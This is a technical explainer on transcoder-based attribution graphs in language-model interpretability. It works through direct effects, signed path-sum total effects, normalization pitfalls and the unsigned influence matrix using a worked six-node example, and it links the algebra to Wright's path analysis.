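# Direct effects and total influence in transcoder attribution graphs

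## What an attribution graph contains and what one edge measures

An attribution graph is a directed graph that describes how a language model arrived at one output on one prompt. Its nodes include the tokens of the prompt, the internal features that were active while the model processed it, and the tokens the model might produce next. Each edge has a number that measures the direct effect of one node on another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use these graphs to break a model's computation into steps a person can follow, such as the steps from "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" to "basketball".

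*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, gave the method its present form. The core procedure comes from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024). Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues then released an open-source library, circuit-tracer, and tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters (*circuit-tracer*, 2025). The research group EleutherAI independently published another implementation, Attribute, as Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen note in their account of how the method spread.

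A single edge covers one step of the computation. An early node can also affect the output through chains of features, and combining the effects of those chains requires a sum over paths. The meaning of that sum depends on what each edge measures.

### The model underneath

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The vector then goes through a stack of layers. Every layer has two sublayers, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and each sublayer adds its output to the running vector instead of replacing it:

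$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \text{attention}, \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

The residual stream is the running vector at a token position. At any depth, it equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier sublayers. This makes attribution possible, because when a later component takes the dot product of the stream with a fixed vector, the result splits into one term for each earlier contribution.

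The MLP works on one position at a time, while attention moves information between positions. Each attention head computes an attention pattern, a set of weights that determine how much a position receives from itself and from each earlier position. The head also applies a linear map, the OV ("output" and "value") matrix, to the information it moves. After the last layer, the model compares the residual stream at the final position with an "unembedding" vector for each token in its vocabulary. The resulting scores are the logits, and a token with a higher logit is more likely to come next.

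### Features in place of neurons

MLP neurons are awkward nodes for a graph, since a single neuron often fires on many unrelated things. A transcoder gets around this by imitating the MLP with a much wider network in which few units are active at once. Each of those units is a feature. For an MLP input x, Dunefsky and colleagues define

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

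where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Training rewards the transcoder for matching the MLP's output and penalizes it for activity in z.

Each feature has two vectors, an encoder vector and a decoder vector. The dot product of the encoder vector with x, plus a bias, is the feature's pre-activation. If the pre-activation exceeds a threshold, the feature is on and its activation equals the pre-activation. Otherwise, its activation is zero. This threshold is the feature's gate. ReLU sets the threshold at zero, while Ameisen and colleagues use JumpReLU, a variant with a separate threshold for each feature. The feature adds its decoder vector, multiplied by its activation, to the output. Many features have a recognizable meaning. In a blind test of 50 random transcoder features from a model with 410 million parameters, Dunefsky and colleagues could interpret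 41.

Sparse autoencoders, an older tool, also produce interpretable features, but they reconstruct an activation from itself. A feature before an MLP still affects a feature after it through the MLP, so the strength of the connection changes with every input. A transcoder replaces the MLP, so the path from one feature's decoder to a later feature's encoder no longer passes through any MLP neuron.

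There are two designs. A per-layer transcoder reconstructs the output of one MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder a feature takes its input at one layer but has a separate decoder vector for its own layer and for each later one, so that the reconstruction at layer ℓ adds up contributions from all features at or below ℓ:

$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

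Here a stands for the activations. The cross-layer design tends to shorten the paths in a graph. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. *circuit-tracer* works with both designs.

### Making the model linear for one prompt

Transcoders only roughly approximate the MLPs they replace. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder and tested it on prompts where the original model predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence. The most likely next token stayed the same in 50% of cases. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still reports about 50% for full replacement.

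The transcoders' errors are easy to correct for a single prompt. One runs the original model, records the error in the transcoders' output at each layer and position, and adds it back as a constant vector. For per-layer transcoders, this error is MLP(x) − TC(x).

Two sources of nonlinearity remain outside the features: the attention patterns and the normalization factors that rescale the residual stream before each sublayer. The method freezes both at their values on the prompt. The result is the local replacement model, in which fixed linear maps connect transcoder features and error terms. On that prompt, its activations and logits are identical to the original model's. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere, so matching on the prompt doesn't guarantee that the two models respond alike to a change.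 Freezing the attention patterns also leaves out any effect a feature has by changing where the model attends.

Only the features' gates are still nonlinear, so each feature's pre-activation is a linear function of earlier activations, plus a constant.

### Nodes and edges

The graph has four kinds of node. Embedding nodes represent the prompt's tokens. Each feature node represents one feature active at one token position. Error nodes represent the part of the MLP outputs that the transcoders fail to reconstruct. Logit nodes represent candidate next tokens. By default, *circuit-tracer* keeps the ten most likely tokens, or fewer if fewer cover 95% of the probability. Edges run from embedding, feature and error nodes to feature and logit nodes. Error nodes have no incoming edges because the method treats their content as given.

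With something like a hundred active features per token position, even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The weight of each edge from a source s to a target t is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

An edge's direct effect, A, is the source's activation on this prompt multiplied by a per-unit weight, w. This weight is the change in the target's pre-activation for each unit of source activation, along paths that pass through no other feature. A has a sign and the same unit as the target's pre-activation. Embeddings and errors have no separate activation to scale, so one can set their activation to 1, which makes A equal to w.

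Dunefsky and colleagues built their method around this split. For two features at the same position whose only link is the residual stream, w is the dot product of the source's decoder vector and the target's encoder vector. Ignoring normalization, w is the same on every prompt and only the activation changes, so w can be informative before anyone runs a prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues took one feature of the first MLP in GPT-2 small and computed how strongly each vocabulary token's embedding would directly excite it. The top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all pieces of European surnames, most of them Polish.

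All the arithmetic from here on uses one invented graph with six nodes: a token T, an error node R, three features F1, F2 and F3, and a logit Y. The activations are F1 = 4, F2 = 3 and F3 = 3, and the logit is Y = 8.

| Edge | Source activation a | Per-unit weight w | Direct effect A |
|---|---|---|---|
| T → F1 | 1 | 4 | +4 |
| T → F3 | 1 | 4 | +4 |
| R → F2 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| F1 → F2 | 4 | 0.5 | +2 |
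| F1 → F3 | 4 | −0.25 | −1 |
| F1 → Y | 4 | −0.25 | −1 |
| F2 → Y | 3 | 2 | +6 |
| F3 → Y | 3 | 1 | +3 |

Pairs that do not appear have a direct effect of zero. F2 and F3 are equally active, but F2 contributes twice as much to the logit Y because its per-unit weight is twice as large. F1 is the most active of the three features but has the smallest direct effect on Y. Negative edges are inhibitory. F1 lowers the pre-activation of F3 by 1 and Y by 1.

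### What the per-unit weight already adds up

An edge looks like a single wire, but w is itself a sum. Suppose a feature adds its decoder vector to the residual stream at some position. The vector can simply stay there until the target's encoder picks it up. On the way, an attention head can also copy it to a later position, multiplied by the frozen attention weight and the head's OV matrix, and a second head higher up can move the copy again. Each route is a product of linear maps, one for every layer it crosses: the identity for a step along the stream, the attention weight times the OV matrix for a step through a head. Adding the products for all routes gives one matrix J, the Jacobian of the frozen model. For per-layer transcoders the weight is then

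$$w_{s \to t} = d_s^{\top} J \, e_t$$

with d for the source's decoder vector and e for the target's encoder vector. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, write it this way for a model that takes images as well as text.

A cross-layer feature has a decoder vector for each layer it adds to, and every one of those layers below the target supplies a term:

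$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(d_s^{\,\ell}\big)^{\top} J_{\ell \to \ell_t} \, e_t$$

The sum stops before the target's own layer because that layer's MLP produces its output after the target takes its input. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) includes the target's layer in the same sum, but the extra term should be zero.

The weight of −0.25 from F1 to Y might be the sum of +0.5 along the residual stream and −0.75 through attention heads. The graph shows only the total, so a small edge weight can result from two large contributions that nearly cancel.

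Logit nodes use the same formula, with a different vector in place of the encoder vector. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses the token's unembedding vector minus the average unembedding vector. A logit node in its graphs therefore measures how far the token's score is above the vocabulary average, and Y = 8 is best read as 8 above that average.

The software computes these numbers without listing the routes one by one. For each target, it places the target's encoder vector at the target's input and runs one backward pass through the model, the procedure that computes gradients in training, while blocking gradients at the attention patterns, the normalization factors and the MLP outputs. The edge from a source is the gradient that arrives at the source's output location, multiplied by the source's decoder vector and activation. One pass yields every edge into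 one target. Hanna and colleagues point out that switching features off in turn takes a new run of the model for each feature. *Circuit-tracer* repeats the backward pass for the logits and for a limited number of features and stores the results in an adjacency matrix. The library's package page, PyPI's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, gives a default limit of 7,500 feature nodes and lists ready-made transcoders for models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

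Papers differ in where they put the activation in their formulas. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes another open library, gives the attribution score as decoder times Jacobian times encoder, with no separate factor for the activation. Taken literally, this product is w. It equals A only if the decoder symbol already includes the activation, as its token-position subscript may indicate.

### "Direct" depends on the list of nodes

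Hanna and Ameisen define a direct effect as one that is "unmediated by other nodes". A direct edge can therefore connect distant nodes, such as a feature in an early layer and an output logit, and the signal may move between token positions several times on the way. In the Michael Jordan prompt, Ameisen and colleagues found direct edges from the "Michael Jordan" features to the "basketball" logit that ran only through attention heads, as well as indirect paths through basketball features.

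A different choice of nodes therefore gives different direct effects for the same model on the same prompt. In a standard transcoder graph, attention heads are not nodes, and their effects are included in the edges. Neuronpedia, a public website for generating and browsing attribution graphs, now also offers graphs for the model Qwen3-1.7B in which attention has its own feature nodes. A route through attention that was previously included in one edge then becomes two edges with a node between them, and the original edge's weight no longer includes that route's contribution.

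An attribution graph can also use MLP neurons as nodes instead of transcoder features. *ADAG* (2026) does this and blocks gradients through the MLPs in between, so an edge measures only the effect that passes through no other neuron. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) also builds graphs from neurons. The advantage of neurons is that their contributions, plus a bias, sum exactly to the MLP's output, so a graph that includes every neuron needs no error nodes. Which nodes are best is still an open question, but interpreting an edge requires knowing which ones the graph uses.

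### The edges into a node add up to its pre-activation

The residual stream at the target's input is a sum of embeddings, decoder vectors times activations, and errors, each carried there by the frozen linear maps. The encoder takes a dot product with that sum. Term by term, this gives the direct effects, and so

$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t}$$

where h is the target's pre-activation and s runs over all nodes with an edge into t.

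The six-node graph passes the check at every node:

- F1 receives 4 from T, and its activation is 4.
- F2 receives 2 from F1 and 1 from R, which makes 3.
- F3 receives 4 from T and −1 from F1, again 3.
- Y receives −1, 6 and 3 from the features, which makes 8.

The sum gives the pre-activation, to which the gate is then applied. All three features here have positive sums, so their gates are open and their activations equal their pre-activations. If the edges into F3 had been +4 and −5, the sum would have been −1 and the activation 0.

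In the original paper, Ameisen and colleagues correctly state that the pre-activation is the sum of the incoming edges, but their accompanying equation mistakenly sums w instead of A. In the example, the weights into Y add up to −0.25 + 2 + 1 = 2.75, while Y's pre-activation is 8. Yang and colleagues print the equation with A.

Neither version has a constant term, and real networks do have constants. The transcoder equations above contain two, the encoder bias and the decoder bias, and attention layers can have biases as well. These add to a pre-activation without belonging to any token or feature. The most careful accounting comes from Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, who carried the method over to image generators. They gather all such constants for a target into one effective bias b and write

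$$h_t - b_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t}$$

Their b includes the target's encoder bias, the decoder biases of earlier transcoders, the constant part of the frozen attention, and some shifts specific to their image model.

Where to put the constants is partly a matter of taste. One could also define the error as whatever the features alone fail to explain, which would put the decoder biases in the error nodes. Mazur and colleagues show that the two arrangements are mathematically equivalent and prefer theirs because the error nodes then contain only what the transcoder failed to reconstruct. But the choice changes the values of the error edges, so two tools could give different values for an edge like R → F2 on the same model with the same transcoder, each correct under its own definition.

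The identity also requires the complete set of edges. Mazur and colleagues discard edges with magnitude below 0.001 and later prune the graph further to make it readable. The sums then no longer match exactly, and Mazur and colleagues use the size of the mismatch to measure how complete the graph is. In the six-node graph, all the biases are zero and no edges are missing.

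## Adding up signed paths: the exact total effect

F1 lowers the logit Y by 1 through its direct edge. It also affects Y indirectly, because it excites F2 and inhibits F3, and both of those features raise Y. The total effect of a source on a target is the signed sum of its effects over every path between them, including the direct edge, with the active features held active.

### One path at a time

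While a feature's gate is open, any change in its pre-activation changes its activation by the same amount. If F1's activation rises by one unit, F2's rises by 0.5, the per-unit weight of the edge between them. Each unit of F2 adds 2 to Y, so the path through F2 raises Y by 0.5 × 2 = 1. The path through F3 changes Y by −0.25 × 1 = −0.25, and the direct edge changes it by another −0.25. The total effect on Y is +0.5 per unit of F1.

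This is the chain rule of calculus. Per-unit weights multiply along a path, the products add up over paths, and the source's activation multiplies the result once:

$$\text{total}_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{p:\, s \to t}\ \prod_{(i \to j) \in p} w_{i \to j}$$

Here p runs over all the paths from s to t, and the product runs over the edges of each path. F1 has an activation of 4, so its effects on Y are:

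| Path | Calculation | Effect on Y |
|---|---|---|
| F1 → Y | 4 × (−0.25) | −1 |
| F1 → F2 → Y | 4 × 0.5 × 2 | +4 |
| F1 → F3 → Y | 4 × (−0.25) × 1 | −1 |
| All paths | | +2 |

F1 therefore raises Y overall, although its direct edge is negative (a later section deals with such reversals).

Setting F1 to zero by hand confirms the result. F2 then receives only the 1 from R, and F3 receives the full 4 from T because nothing inhibits it. Y becomes 2 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 6, which is 2 less than before. The match is exact because F2 and F3 both stayed on. The weights into a target are constant only while the same features are active, a condition Mazur and colleagues state as a "fixed-active-set assumption". In a real model, a large change can switch gates, and how much that matters is an empirical question for later.

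### All paths at once

Listing paths works for six nodes but not for a real graph. Suppose a graph has ten layers of 100 features, and every feature connects to every feature in later layers. At each layer, a path from a token to the logit either passes through one of the 100 features or skips the layer, so there are 101¹⁰ paths, or about 10²⁰.

Matrix multiplication does the same sum without a list. Let W be the matrix of per-unit weights, with a row for each target and a column for each source. The entry of W² for target t and source s is

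$$(W^2)_{ts} = \sum_k w_{k \to t}\, w_{s \to k}$$

which adds up all the two-edge paths from s to t. In the same way, the m-th power adds up all the paths with exactly m edges. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which attributes a model's output to inputs that depend on one another, uses this fact with the same row and column convention. The sum over paths of every length is then

$$P = W + W^2 + W^3 + \dots$$

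The row of P for the target Y contains the per-unit total effects on the logit. Multiplying each by the source's activation gives the total effects:

| Source | One edge (W) | Two edges (W²) | Three edges (W³) | Sum (P) | Activation | Total effect on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| R | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| F1 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| F2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
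| F3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Counting only paths of up to two edges would give T an effect of 3, half the true value. The implementation of *Causal Integrated Gradients* also stops at two steps, but its last term uses a full derivative instead of a single-edge one, so it still includes longer dependencies.

### Why the series always ends

An infinite series of matrix powers can diverge, but the series for an attribution graph always converges because only finitely many of its terms are nonzero. Edges only run from earlier parts of the model to later ones, so if the nodes are listed in that order, every nonzero entry of W lies below the diagonal. *Distributional Equivalence and Structure Learning for Bow-free Acyclic Path Diagrams* (2015) states that for any graph without loops, all the eigenvalues are zero and the longest path has at most d − 1 edges, where d is the number of nodes. Powers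 of W higher than the length of the longest path are zero because there are no paths of that length to sum. A matrix with this property is called nilpotent. In the six-node graph, the longest path is T → F1 → F2 → Y, which has three edges, so W⁴ is the zero matrix.

The closed formula follows. If the longest path has m edges, then

$$(I - W)(I + W + \dots + W^m) = I - W^{m+1} = I$$

where I is the identity matrix. The second bracket is therefore the inverse of I − W, and

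$$P = (I - W)^{-1} - I$$

In practice, the series has far fewer terms than the graph has nodes, because features in the same layer have no edges between them. The blog post *One Nonlinearity Left* tests this on a toy cross-layer transcoder with 8 layers and 306 active features. A chain of features across eight layers has at most seven edges, and the eighth power of the matrix was exactly zero. The test used the unsigned, normalized matrix that circuit-tracing tools compute, but the result also applies to the signed matrix, because nilpotency here depends only on which entries are zero.

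The size of the weights doesn't matter either, although the literature sometimes suggests that it does. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *SCAN*, use transcoder graphs to find and edit facts in language models. They state the inverse formula for a matrix with norm below 1 and prove it as one would prove the formula for a geometric series. That condition is sufficient for any matrix, and some such condition is necessary when a graph has loops, because a path can then go round forever. For an attribution graph it is superfluous. It would even exclude the six-node graph, where W has entries of 4. An appendix to the same paper points out that the matrix is nilpotent and computes the sum by repeating one step,

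$$A_k = A\,A_{k-1} + A$$

starting from A₁ = A. This gives the exact sum once k reaches the length of the longest path.

If only the effects on one target matter, there is a cheaper method that needs no inverse. A source's per-unit total effect on Y is its direct weight plus, for each feature it feeds, the weight of that edge times the feature's own total:

$$P_{Ys} = w_{s \to Y} + \sum_k P_{Yk}\, w_{s \to k}$$

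We can compute each node's total effect on the logit by starting next to the logit and working backward. For each node, we multiply the weight of each outgoing edge by the total effect of the node it reaches, then add the products. F3 has a total effect of 1 and F2 has 2. F1 has −0.25 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.25) = 0.5. R has 2 × 1 = 2, and T has 0.5 × 4 + 1 × 4 = 6. This method uses each edge only once, so the ten-layer graph takes about 450,000 multiplications, even though it has 10²⁰ paths.

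This recursion is ordinary backpropagation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the connection explicit for graphs whose nodes are MLP neurons. Blocking gradients at the neurons in between gives the direct effect of one neuron on another, while letting the gradients through gives the total effect.

They also tested whether direct or total effects make better edge weights, using subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model has to continue "The parents" with "are" and not "is". Starting from the 1,000 top-ranked neurons, they kept the strongest edges by each measure and replaced whatever fell outside the circuit with average activations. Direct effects did better. About 100,000 edges chosen by direct effect preserved over 80% of the model's preference for the right verb. This is probably because an edge weighted by total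 effect also includes routes through other neurons, so the same route counts toward several edges. Total effects are useful for judging how much a node matters to the output, but the graph should be built from direct effects.

### From the sources to the logit

In the table above, the total effects of T and R on Y are 6 and 2, which add up to 8, the value of Y. This holds in general. The logit is the sum of its incoming edges, and each feature's activation is in turn the sum of the edges into that feature. Substituting these sums for the activations, again and again, eventually leaves only nodes with no incoming edges. With a for the vector of all activations (Y included) and u for the vector that holds the sources' values and is zero elsewhere, the argument takes one line:

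$$a = W a + u \quad\Longrightarrow\quad a = (I - W)^{-1} u$$

So the embeddings and error nodes account for the whole logit, and the features pass along the contributions of those nodes. Attribution methods with this property are called conservative. R is an error node, so a quarter of Y comes from something the transcoders did not explain.

Biases are additional sources. If b is the vector of biases, u + b replaces u, and each bias travels along the same outgoing edges as the rest of its node's activation. Suppose the 1 that F2 receives from R came from F2's encoder bias instead. That bias would have a total effect of 1 × 2 = 2 on Y, and omitting it would leave 2 of the 8 unexplained.

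Graphs of neurons need an extra rule for gated MLPs, which many recent models use. A gated MLP multiplies two quantities, u and v, that both depend on the input. Multiplying each quantity by its gradient credits the full product uv to u and again to v, so the total is twice what it should be. Arora and colleagues halve the gradient at each such multiplication, which restores conservation from layer to layer. *ADAG* also conserves attribution, by freezing the nonlinearities. Transcoder graphs avoid the problem because a transcoder replaces the whole MLP, including its gating.

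Total effects add up to the logit only for a set of nodes that every path from a source crosses exactly once. The total effects of F1, F2 and F3 sum to 2 + 6 + 3 = 11, which is more than the logit, because F2's 6 already includes the 4 that came from F1, and F3's 3 includes the −1 that came from F1.

The overlap matters when someone changes several features together. In linear causal models, a node's contribution to a joint intervention excludes the paths that run through the other nodes under intervention, as *Graphical Criteria for Efficient Total Effect Estimation via Adjustment* (2019) describes. If someone sets both F1 and F2 to zero, F1's path through F2 no longer counts. F1 then contributes −1 − 1 = −2 and F2 still contributes 6, so the predicted drop in Y is 4. A direct calculation gives the same result, since F3 rises to 4 and is then the only feature contributing to Y. Adding the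 separate totals, 2 and 6, would have predicted a drop of 8.

### Why multiplying edge weights gives the wrong answer

The edges of an attribution graph are usually labeled with direct effects A, not per-unit weights w, so multiplying the labels along a path does not generally give the path's effect. For F1 → F2 → Y, the product is 2 × 6 = 12, but the true effect is 4.

The factor of 3 between the two is F2's activation, which is already part of the 6 on the edge F2 → Y. But F1 isn't responsible for all of F2's activation. It supplies 2 of the 3 units, and the edge F1 → F2 already records this. Multiplying by the full 6 therefore brings in F2's activation a second time:

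$$A_{s \to k}\, A_{k \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to k}\, a_k\, w_{k \to t} = a_k \times (\text{true path effect})$$

The product also has the wrong units. Each A is in units of its target's pre-activation, so the product is in units of F2 times units of Y. On longer paths, the error grows with each intermediate feature. For example, T → F1 → F2 → Y gives 4 × 2 × 6 = 48 instead of 4.

If the error were the same for every path, it would at least leave the ranking of nodes intact. But it depends on how active the intermediate features are. Adding up raw products in the six-node graph gives the following:

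| Source | Sum of raw edge products | True total effect on Y |
|---|---|---|
| T | 44 | 6 |
| R | 6 | 2 |
| F1 | 8 | 2 |
| F2 | 6 | 6 |
| F3 | 3 | 3 |

F1 moves from last to first among the three features. The raw sums for T and R total 50, while the logit is 8.

Liu and colleagues compute their total attribution in this way. They motivate the two-step score with the chain rule, which multiplies derivatives, but the scores they multiply are derivatives times activations. Their matrix therefore gives extra weight to paths through strongly active features. The scores may still work for choosing which features to edit, which is how they use them. Over 1,000 successive edits, their method beat the alternatives on almost every measure. This is evidence that the chosen features are useful, though it doesn't show that the scores correctly measure effects on the output.

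### Dividing by the target's activation

The simplest remedy is to use w throughout. If only the direct effects are at hand, dividing each one by its target's activation works as well:

$$N_{s \to t} = \frac{A_{s \to t}}{a_t} = \frac{a_s\, w_{s \to t}}{a_t}$$

For the logit, which has no gate, a is simply its value. Along a path, each intermediate activation now appears once above the line and once below it, and cancels:

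$$N_{s \to k}\, N_{k \to t} = \frac{a_s\, w_{s \to k}}{a_k} \cdot \frac{a_k\, w_{k \to t}}{a_t} = \frac{a_s\, w_{s \to k}\, w_{k \to t}}{a_t}$$

The path F1 → F2 → Y becomes 2/3 × 6/8 = 1/2. This is the path's effect as a share of Y, and half of 8 is 4, as it should be. The proof for all paths together is just as short. Let D be the diagonal matrix of activations. Then

$$N = D^{-1} W D \quad\Longrightarrow\quad N^m = D^{-1} W^m D$$

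because every inner D meets a D⁻¹. Summing over m shows that the path sums of N are the true total effects divided by the target's activation. For T and R they are 6/8 and 2/8, which add up to 1.

When a graph is complete and has no biases, a node's activation equals the sum of its incoming edges. Dividing those edges by the activation therefore normalizes the row, so that each node's inputs add up to 1. This keeps the signs, so a share can be negative or greater than 1. F3, for example, gets 4/3 from T and −1/3 from F1. Circuit-tracing tools also normalize rows, but they take absolute values first, so the cancellation no longer holds in general.

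The equivalence fails if the graph omits something that contributes to an activation. Suppose again that 1 of F2's 3 units comes from a bias, and that the graph has no node for it. The only edge into F2 is then the 2 from F1. Dividing by the sum of the incoming edges gives F1 a share of 2/2 = 1 instead of 2/3, so the path through F2 gets an effect of 1 × 6 = 6, which wrongly attributes the bias's contribution to F1. Dividing by the actual activation of 3 still gives the correct effect of 4, and the shares into F2 sum to 2/3, which shows that a third is missing. Pruning can cause the same error because it also removes incoming edges.

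A logit near zero causes a different problem. An active transcoder feature always has a positive activation, but a logit can have any value. Suppose the six-node graph had another source whose direct effect of −7.9 on Y reduced Y to 0.1. The shares of T and R would then be 60 and 20, and the new source's share would be −79. These still add up to 1, but they are useless as percentages. If Y were −2, T would have a share of −3 even though it raises the logit. If Y were exactly zero, the shares would be undefined. T and R have effects of 6 and 2 in all of these cases, so it is safer to report effects than shares.

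Arora and colleagues have a formula that avoids dividing by the logit. Their "attribution flow" divides an edge by its target's activation and multiplies the result by the target's total effect on the output:

$$\text{flow}_{s \to t} = \frac{A_{s \to t}}{a_t} \times \text{total}_{t \to Y}$$

The flow measures how much of the output comes from s through paths that begin with that edge. For F1 → F2 it is 2/3 × 6 = 4, and for R → F2 it is 1/3 × 6 = 2. These add up to F2's total effect of 6. F1's three outgoing edges have flows of 4, −1 and −1, which add up to its total effect of 2. Neurons, unlike transcoder features, can have negative activations. The division also corrects the sign of an edge into a negative neuron, which would otherwise be misleading.

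### Tracing paths backward through transcoders

Dunefsky and colleagues had a version of the path sum before attribution graphs took their present form. Their algorithm starts from a target feature and traces its causes backward, keeping a vector f′ that measures how strongly anything in the residual stream affects the target along the path so far. At the start, f′ is the target's encoder vector. When the path passes through feature i, the algorithm records the feature's attribution and then computes a new vector:

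$$\text{attribution} = z_i\,(f' \cdot d_i), \qquad f = (f' \cdot d_i)\, e_i$$

Here z is the feature's activation, d its decoder vector and e its encoder vector. The activation enters the attribution but not the new vector, so the next step back multiplies only per-unit weights. In the six-node graph, F2's attribution to Y is 3 × 2 = 6, and the vector passed back is 2 times F2's encoder vector. F1's attribution along this path is then 4 × (2 × 0.5) = 4, with no double counting. For an attention head, the new vector is the old one multiplied by the transposed OV matrix and the attention weight, so heads are separate steps on a path. Later graphs include them in the edges instead.

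Because the number of paths grows very quickly, the algorithm is greedy. At each step it extends the current paths in every possible way and keeps only the N with the highest attributions. Another procedure then merges the paths into a graph, where an edge's score is the sum over all distinct paths that end in that edge when traced back from the target. The procedure tracks which path segments it has already counted to avoid counting them twice, since the two-step path from Y through F2 to F1 contains the one-step path from Y to F2. If all paths and biases are included and there is no transcoder error, the scores of the edges into a node add up to the node's own score. These scores are the same quantity as the attribution flow.

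A sum over only some of the paths can be too high or too low. The published pseudocode ranks attributions by signed value, which puts inhibitory paths at the bottom. On the six-node graph with N = 2, it keeps the two positive paths from T, which contribute 4 each, and drops the two negative ones, which contribute −1 each. T's total is then 8 instead of 6, and R's contribution disappears. Summing over all paths before pruning avoids these errors.

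### The same algebra in genetics and the social sciences

The sum over signed paths is about a century old. According to *An overview of structural equation modeling*, the geneticist Sewall Wright developed path analysis because he was dissatisfied with partial correlations, which fell well short of a causal explanation. He drew diagrams of arrows between variables and used them to split correlations into direct effects, indirect effects and common causes. Wright's *Statistical Methods in Biology* (1931) gives the rule that each path contributes the product of the coefficients along it. A path that contributes to a correlation may also include one two-headed arrow, which represents a correlation that the diagram leaves unexplained. Attribution graphs have no two-headed arrows, because every edge has a direction.

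Geneticists still use the rule. *Structural Model Analysis of Multiple Quantitative Traits* applies it to the effects of gene locations on traits. An indirect path's effect is the product of its signed coefficients, and the total effect is the sum over direct and indirect paths. The paper expresses coefficients in units of standard deviations so that variables with different scales are comparable. This multiplies each coefficient by the source's standard deviation and divides it by the target's, so the intermediate standard deviations cancel along a path, just as activations do in N.

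Path analysis grew into structural equation modeling, where each variable is a linear function of its causes plus an error term. *Application of Mathematical Optimization Procedures to Intervention Effects in Structural Equation Models* (2011) defines a total effect as the change in one variable when another increases by 1 and all error terms stay at zero. This is P, the per-unit quantity before multiplication by an activation. The paper credits its matrix result on total effects to Bollen (1987) and Sobel (1990). *SEMgraph* (2021), a software package for analyzing gene networks, uses the inverse formula and defines the indirect effect as the total effect minus the direct effect. For F1, the indirect effect is 2 − (−1) = +3.

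The formula applies wherever linear effects spread through a graph without loops. Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification*, use it for people who change their own attributes to get a better decision from a classifier. Changing one attribute can change others, as when a better diet lowers cholesterol. They call the sum of matrix powers "a well-known result" and include a proof only for completeness. Their matrix, like the one in *SEMgraph*, has sources in the rows and targets in the columns, so it is laid out as the transpose of W. Both papers also keep the identity matrix in the sum, which gives every variable an effect of 1 on itself.

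To use a structural equation model, a geneticist has to assume a diagram and estimate its coefficients from data on many individuals, and a wrong diagram gives wrong effects. In an attribution graph, the software computes the weights from the language model's own parameters instead of estimating them. But as *SEMgraph* notes, effects in a nonlinear model depend on the reference point, which in an attribution graph is a single prompt.

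## The influence matrix that circuit-tracing tools compute

An attribution graph can have thousands of nodes, too many to read. Circuit-tracing tools choose which ones to show by ranking them by influence, a sum over paths that ignores signs. Ameisen and colleagues introduced it as an importance score for nodes. Influence always lies between 0 and 1, which makes it easier to interpret than signed shares. In the earlier example, a source with a direct effect of −7.9 reduced Y to 0.1 and got a share of −79. Its influence would be 7.9/17.9, or 0.44.

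### From edges to influence

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Replace every direct effect with its absolute value. (Setting negative effects to zero is an alternative.)
2. Divide the edges into each target by their sum, so that the target's inputs add up to 1.
3. Add up the products of these normalized edges over all paths between each pair of nodes.
4. Average the results for the logit nodes, weighting each logit by its token's probability.

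The first two steps produce a normalized matrix, with a row for each target and a column for each source:

$$\hat{A}_{ts} = \frac{|A_{s \to t}|}{\sum_k |A_{k \to t}|}$$

For the six-node graph, its nonzero rows are:

| Target | from T | from R | from F1 | from F2 | from F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F2 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| F3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

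The direct effects on Y are −1, 6 and 3. Their absolute values sum to 10, so the normalized inputs are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. T and R have no incoming edges, so their rows contain only zeros. The published pseudocode always divides by at least 10⁻⁸, so these rows stay at zero instead of producing an error.

The third step uses the same series as the exact total effect:

$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \dots = (I - \hat{A})^{-1} - I$$

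As before, the series ends because the graph has no loops. B is the influence matrix, and its entry for target t and source s is the influence of s on t. F1, for example, has three paths to Y, so its influence on Y is

$$0.1 + 0.6 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.56$$

The full row of B for Y is T = 0.80, R = 0.20, F1 = 0.56, F2 = 0.60 and F3 = 0.30. The fourth step doesn't change these values because there is only one logit.

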